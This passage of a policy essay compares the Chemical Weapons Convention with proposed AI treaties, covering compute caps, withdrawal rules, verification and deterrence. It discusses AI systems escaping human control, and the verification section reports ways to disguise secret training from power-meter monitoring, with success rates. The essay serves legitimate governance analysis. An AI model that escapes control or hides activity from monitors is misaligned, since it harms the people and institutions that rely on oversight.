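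The general laws of war would still apply. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, with any weapon and against any enemy. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the main modern treaty on the subject, an enemy's violations do not release a state from its duties towards civilians. The proposed rules on autonomous weapons would add specific bans to these duties.

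### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Some researchers have proposed treaties that would go much further than any current limit. An early example, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on both the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It proposed barring anyone from using more than 10<sup>21</sup> operations to train a model, one ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

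*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed text. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to threaten human survival. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a level some existing models have exceeded. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

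The training ban in Article IV has no exception for cases where a rival breaks the rules or refuses to join. Reciprocity matters mainly for getting the treaty started. The drafters estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that eventually includes almost every state.

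**Non-parties.** The coalition would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website for the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise allows only parties to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with outsiders too, but MIRI's draft also permits force. If there is credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence, a party may sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb them, even if the country never signed the treaty.

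**Breach.** A party that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council finds a violation, it may order closer monitoring, require the offender to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. The other parties may attack the offender's data centres, but the draft does not permit them to start banned training runs of their own. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly ruled out retaliation with gas but left other military responses open.

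A party may leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it must give 12 months' notice instead of 90 days. During that time it must remove its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. It could therefore not lawfully use withdrawal to join a race that a rival had started, whereas a state that leaves the Convention may start making gas once its notice expires.

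The draft still leaves room for a legal argument for release. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties in which one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, and it allows any of those others to suspend the treaty for itself. Lawyers commonly give disarmament treaties as the example, and a treaty against superintelligence would fit well, since one successful violation could endanger everyone. MIRI could reply that the draft's own articles on breach take priority. That reply would be stronger if Article IV included the words "never under any circumstances".

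Inspections under MIRI's draft would also depend more on consent than those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the suspected state no say in whether a challenge inspection goes ahead. The draft requires consensus in a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so as written it would let either country block an inspection of its own territory. It relies on the two countries' intelligence services to compensate for this weakness.

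The American and Chinese inspectors could also bring reciprocity back in practice. Both must approve medium-sized training runs, so if either country suspected the other of cheating, it could, without breaking the treaty, refuse to approve runs that would otherwise be allowed. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret rival project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

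### Treaties that depend on risk

The condition in another proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, concerns what AI can do rather than what rivals do. In *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory suggests that the parties, including at least the United States and China, would stop potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. It bases this on "if-then commitments", promises that take effect when a model shows a specified dangerous capability.

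In the longer version by Scholefield and colleagues, models above a computing threshold would undergo audits during development. If public AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state responsible for the developer would have to make it pause, even if a rival continued. Unlike MIRI's draft, the proposal is a list of provisions, and it has no clause on non-parties, withdrawal or what other parties may do after a breach.

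| Question | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the main limit apply? | As soon as a state is bound by the treaty | As soon as a state is bound by the treaty | When auditors find an unacceptable risk |
| Does a rival's breach release the others? | No | No, though general treaty law leaves an argument | Not addressed |
| How does it treat non-parties? | Limits on chemical trade | Denial of AI chips, and possible attack | Not addressed |
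| What must a departing state do? | Give 90 days' notice | Give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its AI hardware | Not addressed |

A risk condition could also introduce reciprocity indirectly. Scholefield and colleagues note that some audits need such close access to a model that only the institute in the developer's own country may be able to do them. The United States would then have to trust China's findings that Chinese models were safe, and vice versa. China has no official AI safety institute, but five Chinese organisations together do similar work. If either government doubted the other's audits, it would have a reason to set a higher threshold for "unacceptable" risk at home, and could do so without invoking a clause about its rival.

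## Could limits on AI drop those conditions in the same way?

Governments could give up retaliation with gas partly because of what gas is like, and partly because of what the Chemical Weapons Convention put in its place. Five features mattered most:

- Gas had modest military value, especially against well-protected troops.
- A victim could reply by other means, such as bombing.
- Masks and antidotes gave some defence, and a state could own them without owning gas.
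- Inspectors could count the declared weapons and watch their destruction.
- Almost every state joined, so few possible attackers remained outside.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly describes the success of arms control in general as depending on how countries weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and on whether a limit is feasible. An essay from the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, treats the path from the Geneva Protocol's "hefty reservations" to the Convention as a pattern for regulating new weapons. Whether limits on AI can follow that pattern depends on the kind of limit.

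### A simple test

A rough cost-benefit test combines the five features. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a government can get a mutual ban only by giving up its right to reply in kind, and let:

- *b* be its gain from the mutual ban;
- *p* be the chance that a rival breaks the ban;
- *r* be the value of replying in kind after a breach;
- *s* be the value of the best reply that the ban permits.

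After a breach, the government loses the difference between *r* and *s*. Dropping the condition therefore pays if *b* > *p*(*r* − *s*).

| Invented case | *b* | *p* | *r* | *s* | *p*(*r* − *s*) | Drop the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other replies are nearly as good | 10 | 0.1 | 30 | 25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Only a reply in kind is much use | 10 | 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 24 | No |

In the first case, the government should drop the condition even if it expects a breach, because it would lose only 5 by being unable to reply in kind. In the second, it should drop the condition only if the chance of a breach is below 12.5 per cent.

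Low military value reduces *r*, while good defences and strong conventional forces raise *s*. Inspections reduce *p* if they discourage cheating, and wide membership raises *b*.

The test treats the chance of a breach as fixed, but the Convention's American critics argued that giving up retaliation would invite attacks. To allow for this, let *L* be the damage a breach does before any reply, and let the chance of a breach rise from *p* to *q* once the government drops its condition. The expected loss from dropping the condition is then *q*(*L* − *s*) − *p*(*L* − *r*). With *L* = 60 and the other numbers from the first case, dropping the condition is still worthwhile if the chance of a breach triples to 0.3, since the expected loss is 7.5. If the chance quadruples to 0.4, the expected loss is 11 and dropping the condition is no longer worthwhile.

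An average can also hide the worst outcome. A government may refuse to accept even a small chance of national defeat, however much it expects to gain on average.

### A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons

Among bans on a single use of AI, the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches comes closest to passing this test. The United States and China made that promise in 2024 without a reciprocity condition.

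Trump and Xi agreed on something broader when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, and that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a more general appeal by Xi to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

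A government loses little by keeping the nuclear promise if its rival breaks it, because it still has its nuclear weapons and its leaders can still order their use. Copying the rival would add a second machine that could start a war by mistake, without making the first any safer. The main exception is a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. It might want an automatic system to guarantee retaliation, though it could instead authorize other officers to order it.

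The main weakness of limits on AI is inspection. No nuclear power is likely to show its launch software to a rival, and an officer who approves whatever a computer recommends provides little human control. But a government can tolerate a high chance of cheating where *r* and *s* are almost equal.

Bans on other military uses would be harder to make unconditional. A drone that picks its own targets may react faster than one that waits for a human, so an army that kept its promise not to use such drones could lose battles to an enemy that used them. The word "major" in Bessent's account excludes most of these targeting decisions.

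### Required safeguards

If a developer releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, its competitors gain money and time by weakening their own safeguards, but no protection from that model. The clauses in company policies that allow this therefore protect a company's competitive position much more than they protect anyone from a rival's model.

Governments have better responses to an unsafe model than copying it. They can keep it out of their markets, fine its developer, and prepare hospitals and computer networks for misuse. The case for a release clause is also weaker when everyone who sells in a large market faces the same costs, as under the EU's AI Act. Required safeguards are therefore a reasonable candidate for an unconditional rule, at least where they cost little compared with the value of access to the market.

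Limits on AI are much harder to verify than the destruction of a shell. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI assurance, argues that even well-run tests of a model's behaviour cannot establish that the model has no hidden objectives or that its dangerous abilities stay within known limits. Methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to establish these things either. A rule that requires specific steps, such as securing models against theft or reporting incidents, would be easier to check than one that requires a model to be safe.

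Membership is also a problem, because a developer not bound by the rules may publish a model for anyone to download. Penalizing the developer afterward would not recall the copies.

### A cap on training

A cap on the computing power used to train models is the hardest of the three limits to make unconditional. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, and it calls reciprocal restraint implausible because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause. If that is right, a state that keeps to a cap while its rival breaks it could lose far more than an army that faces gas and has none of its own.

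The table compares the three limits with the chemical case.

| Feature | Chemical weapons | No AI decision on nuclear launch | Required safeguards | Cap on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of what states or companies give up | Modest | Small for most nuclear powers | Mainly commercial | Possibly decisive |
| Other replies | Conventional force, sanctions | All existing military forces | Fines, exclusion from markets | Sanctions, denial of chips, sabotage |
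| Defence without copying | Masks, antidotes | Weapons and commanders that survive an attack | Better security and health systems | Uncertain against far more capable AI |
| Checks | Good for declared stocks | Very poor | Fair for specific steps, poor for results | Promising for declared sites, weak for hidden ones |
| Membership needed | Nearly all states | Nuclear powers | Developers of capable models | Few states at first, more as training gets cheaper |

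A cap also includes no step equivalent to destroying a chemical weapons stockpile. Developers use the same chips for training models and for serving customers, so a government that obeyed the cap for years would still have the equipment and engineers to break it.

Limits on AI have one advantage over the chemical case because chip production is far more concentrated than the industry chemical inspectors have to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

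### Can inspectors verify a training cap?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden capacity. They think existing ideas could handle the first two, as a last resort by switching off a site or halting chip production. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips.

Research on known sites has made some progress. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether an outside power meter could reveal secret training. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. In simulations, the method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

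They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme changes in the amount of work per cycle succeeded, concealing training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples. Over a whole day, however, the meter detected at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. But the power data were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

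A second approach records the data that flow in and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design that provides raw evidence of how the chips are used. The design does not attempt to find undeclared chips. Power meters cannot find them either, because someone must already know where the chips are to install a meter.

Satellites can reliably spot hidden data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that smaller ones may escape notice. They also report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, used public sources to locate large facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

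An H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. A training run on 10,000 H100s would therefore reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, in about three days. A run on a hundred would take nine or ten months and use about a hundredth of the power that satellites can reliably detect.

Better methods let developers achieve the same results with less computing, so a cap on computing may also need limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce such limits, including interviews, whistleblower rewards and automatic reviews of code. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind two well-known models took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Many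 ideas need larger tests before they are useful, and those tests are easier to detect. Scher also suggests international search warrants modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals still depend on tools that do not exist in a suitable form, such as trustworthy meters on chips and cryptographic proof of what a company trained. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. But even good tools would need political consent. In September 2026, after his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said that the United States was leading and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

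### How much could change in 90 days?

A state that had obeyed the Chemical Weapons Convention would still have no gas when its 90 days' notice ran out, but AI could change a great deal in that time. One common measure of AI progress is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes in about half of its attempts. If this length doubles every four months, then in 90 days, or about 2.96 months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>2.96/4</sup>, or about 1.7. At that rate, models would go from six-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks during the notice period. With four months' notice the length would double, and with the 12 months in MIRI's draft it would grow eightfold.

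This calculation is limited because task length doesn't measure military power, and a model that fails half the time may be useless for dangerous work. Test tasks are also tidier than most real ones. The growth rate comes from an industry that trains freely, while a country that had obeyed a cap might restart slowly, or quickly if it had saved up chips and ideas. The figure of 1.7 shows only that a notice period short for chemical weapons may be long for AI.

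*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends four months' notice, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match them and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months. MIRI's longer notice period instead protects the remaining members from a state that is leaving. One notice period cannot serve both purposes well, because each extra month that delays a state that is cheating or abandoning the agreement also delays a member that needs to leave to protect itself.

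Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause by two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and their total computing power doubles every six months. If the weaker country starts cheating when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it starts a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Under a treaty that requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, a leader that discovered the cheating could therefore lose its lead before it was free to restart.

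Faster cheating requires more monitoring, which costs money. In Gan's main example, the pause is worth its cost to both countries for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to predict dates. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In the same example, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after a 36-month pause.

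At the start of Gan's pause, monitoring with a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breach in time is enough to deter one. But it deters a country from cheating because that country expects the other to restart its own programme in response. Gan's agreement therefore relies on a release clause like those in the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, and an unconditional version would need another penalty of similar weight.

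### Would copying a breach gain anything?

Supporters of a firm ban can argue that a superintelligent system might escape its builder's control, whereas a state that used gas could keep it under control. If a rival's system escaped, a second uncontrolled system would not help anyone. On this argument *r* is zero or even negative, so a government should drop its reciprocity condition however likely a breach is.

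Part of this argument is widely shared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the United States could lose a race, provoke a war or see AI escape human control, and that the last of these could be far worse than the others. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour deterrence, also argue that a state endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI. They think this loss of control is highly likely if developers let AI systems improve themselves at full speed.

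The argument works only if the rival loses control of its AI system. If the rival keeps control, it may gain a great advantage, and a government that refused to copy the breach would have lost its chance to match it. The value of copying therefore depends on how likely each government thinks the system is to escape.

In an example from *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese success and Chinese loss of control as equally bad. On these figures, building looks safer. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would make holding back look safer.

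The paper calls this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The example supports making an agreement, but it doesn't show that a government should keep its promise after the other side breaks its own. Once the United States knew that China was building, the 20 per cent figure would rise, and the case for racing would seem stronger.

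Governments may also accept a high risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Many breaches would also stop well short of superintelligence. A model trained slightly above the cap might be a better hacking tool without being much more dangerous to its owner, so another government could benefit from copying the breach.

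Gan's formulas show a further difficulty. In the example, a country values control over the outcome at 4 and its survival, apart from control, at 1. Restarting after a breach recovers 1.2 units of strategic value and loses 0.8 to spending and added risk, so it is worthwhile. If the value of survival rises above 3 and nothing else changes, restarting is no longer worthwhile, but an unanswered breach remains tempting until that value passes 8.

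Between 3 and 8, each government would like to cheat if it could get away with it, but neither would want to copy the other's cheating by restarting its own programme. A victim that believed copying gains nothing would sincerely hold back, and a cheat could take advantage of that. Unless both governments are very frightened of the technology, an unconditional cap needs a punishment other than copying.

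### Deterrence, conditional treaties and firm bans

Hendrycks and colleagues propose such a punishment. They expect states to respond to a dangerous AI project by sabotaging it, first through spying and cyberattacks and in the worst case by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading powers. They reject a voluntary moratorium because, without checks or the threat of force, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work.

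Sabotage is not retaliation in kind, because it stops the rival's project instead of starting another one. In the simple test, it raises *s*. The deterrence camp therefore offers something an unconditional ban needs, and MIRI's draft treaty permits similar attacks. The two camps disagree mainly about whether a treaty can come first. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections and do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

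*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees some promise in deterrence but expects it to slow AI development, not stop it for good. It also warns of military escalation. If companies learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. A reply adds little to *s* if the government is afraid to use it.

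Other writers defend reciprocity as a way to keep an agreement stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a side that quickly detects cheating can abandon the agreement at once, so the cheater gains only a small lead. Even PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, accepts part of this reasoning. It says that nobody can expect countries or companies to pause for long if others do not, and it calls for a global treaty.

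This argument is strong when the main danger is falling behind rivals, but weaker when the main danger is the technology itself, because enforcement then means doing what the treaty was meant to prevent. The Existential Risk Observatory avoids this problem by tying its proposed treaty to the risk from AI rather than to rivals' behaviour.

Supporters of firm bans also have a point about false accusations. Italy and Iraq both excused their use of gas by blaming the enemy, and a secret training run leaves less evidence than a gas attack. A release clause would let a government that wanted to race claim that its rival had started first, and other countries might be unable to disprove it.

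Some supporters of prohibition want to ban certain levels of AI permanently. Finke notes that such a treaty would have no condition for ending, and cites the UN Charter as an example. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Their argument requires governments to take the danger seriously, but not to trust each other's good intentions.

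Public statements do not yet suggest that limits on AI could drop those conditions. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not put "brakes" on AI.

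### Is the chemical comparison a good one?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the Convention and the OPCW as a model for controlling AI chips, which have both harmless and dangerous uses. It argues that inspectors manage to police chemical weapons even though many of the ingredients also have civilian uses and factories can conceal production.

Uppsala University (2026) is more doubtful in an article comparing autonomous weapons with biological ones. Developers can build both with civilian equipment, and some of the powers that blocked inspections for biological weapons in 2001 now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. The article says that verification needs mutual trust, but that states now feel very vulnerable and the period after the Cold War that offered such trust has ended. It asks whether governments can create another such period instead of waiting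 for one.

Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* says that AI poses "unique challenges for arms control" because people can apply it so easily to civilian or military technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear weapons, reports another objection, that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but do not agree about the risks of AI. Gas had also caused visible harm before 1925.

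The comparison works best for inspections of civilian industry and worst for the finished product. A shell filled with sarin has no peaceful use, so a state that destroys it loses only a weapon. A model trained above a cap might help criminals break into hospital computers, but it might also help scientists find new medicines, and treaty members would give up such benefits every year. This loss reduces *b*, and it explains why the limits in most AI proposals, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban, are meant to end eventually.

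The objection is much weaker against a narrow ban on use, because a country can keep a human in charge of its nuclear weapons without giving up any of AI's medical benefits.

### Conditional first, unconditional later?

A staged agreement could let governments avoid choosing between a weak promise now and a strong one that nobody will sign. Finke recommends that a limit on training begin with a fixed period in which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which AI development could safely continue, and members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. His stages concern when to relax the limit, but governments could use the same approach to remove a reciprocity condition.

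They could begin with the promises that cost least to keep, such as human control over nuclear launches and basic safeguards, and make these unconditional at once. A cap on training could start with a narrow release clause. It might require independent evidence of a breach, permit only a response in proportion to it, and restore the limit when the offender complied. The parties would then remove the clause once the checks had met agreed standards:

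1. Inspectors have accounted for nearly all advanced chips, including those that had no known owner.
2. In trials, monitoring finds secret training well before a cheat could catch up.
3. The parties have agreed on a penalty that does not involve racing, and have shown that they can carry it out.
4. Every country able to train models above the cap has joined or cannot obtain the chips.

The fourth standard has an awkward precedent in the American plan to keep 2 per cent of the country's chemical weapons until every capable state had joined. Like that plan, a conditional stage without an end date might never end, because any government that preferred to keep its condition could simply find fault with the inspections.

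Delay is also a bigger problem for AI limits than it was for the chemical negotiators. In Gan's model, the time available to answer a breach shrinks as countries add chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become harder to find as training needs fewer chips. Checks that would be good enough today might fail by the time everyone had agreed to rely on them. To keep its later stages feasible, a staged cap would probably have to limit production of new chips from the start, or at least put them under inspection.

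The Chemical Weapons Convention's unconditional ban applied from the start, before its checks had succeeded and while inspectors were still monitoring the stockpiles. The closest equivalent for AI would be to guard the largest groups of chips and switch off any whose use inspectors could not verify, which Koopmanschap and Barten list among existing proposals. This would allow an earlier unconditional promise, but at a much higher economic cost.

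Current diplomacy is far from either version. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the United States and China might notify each other of AI incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.
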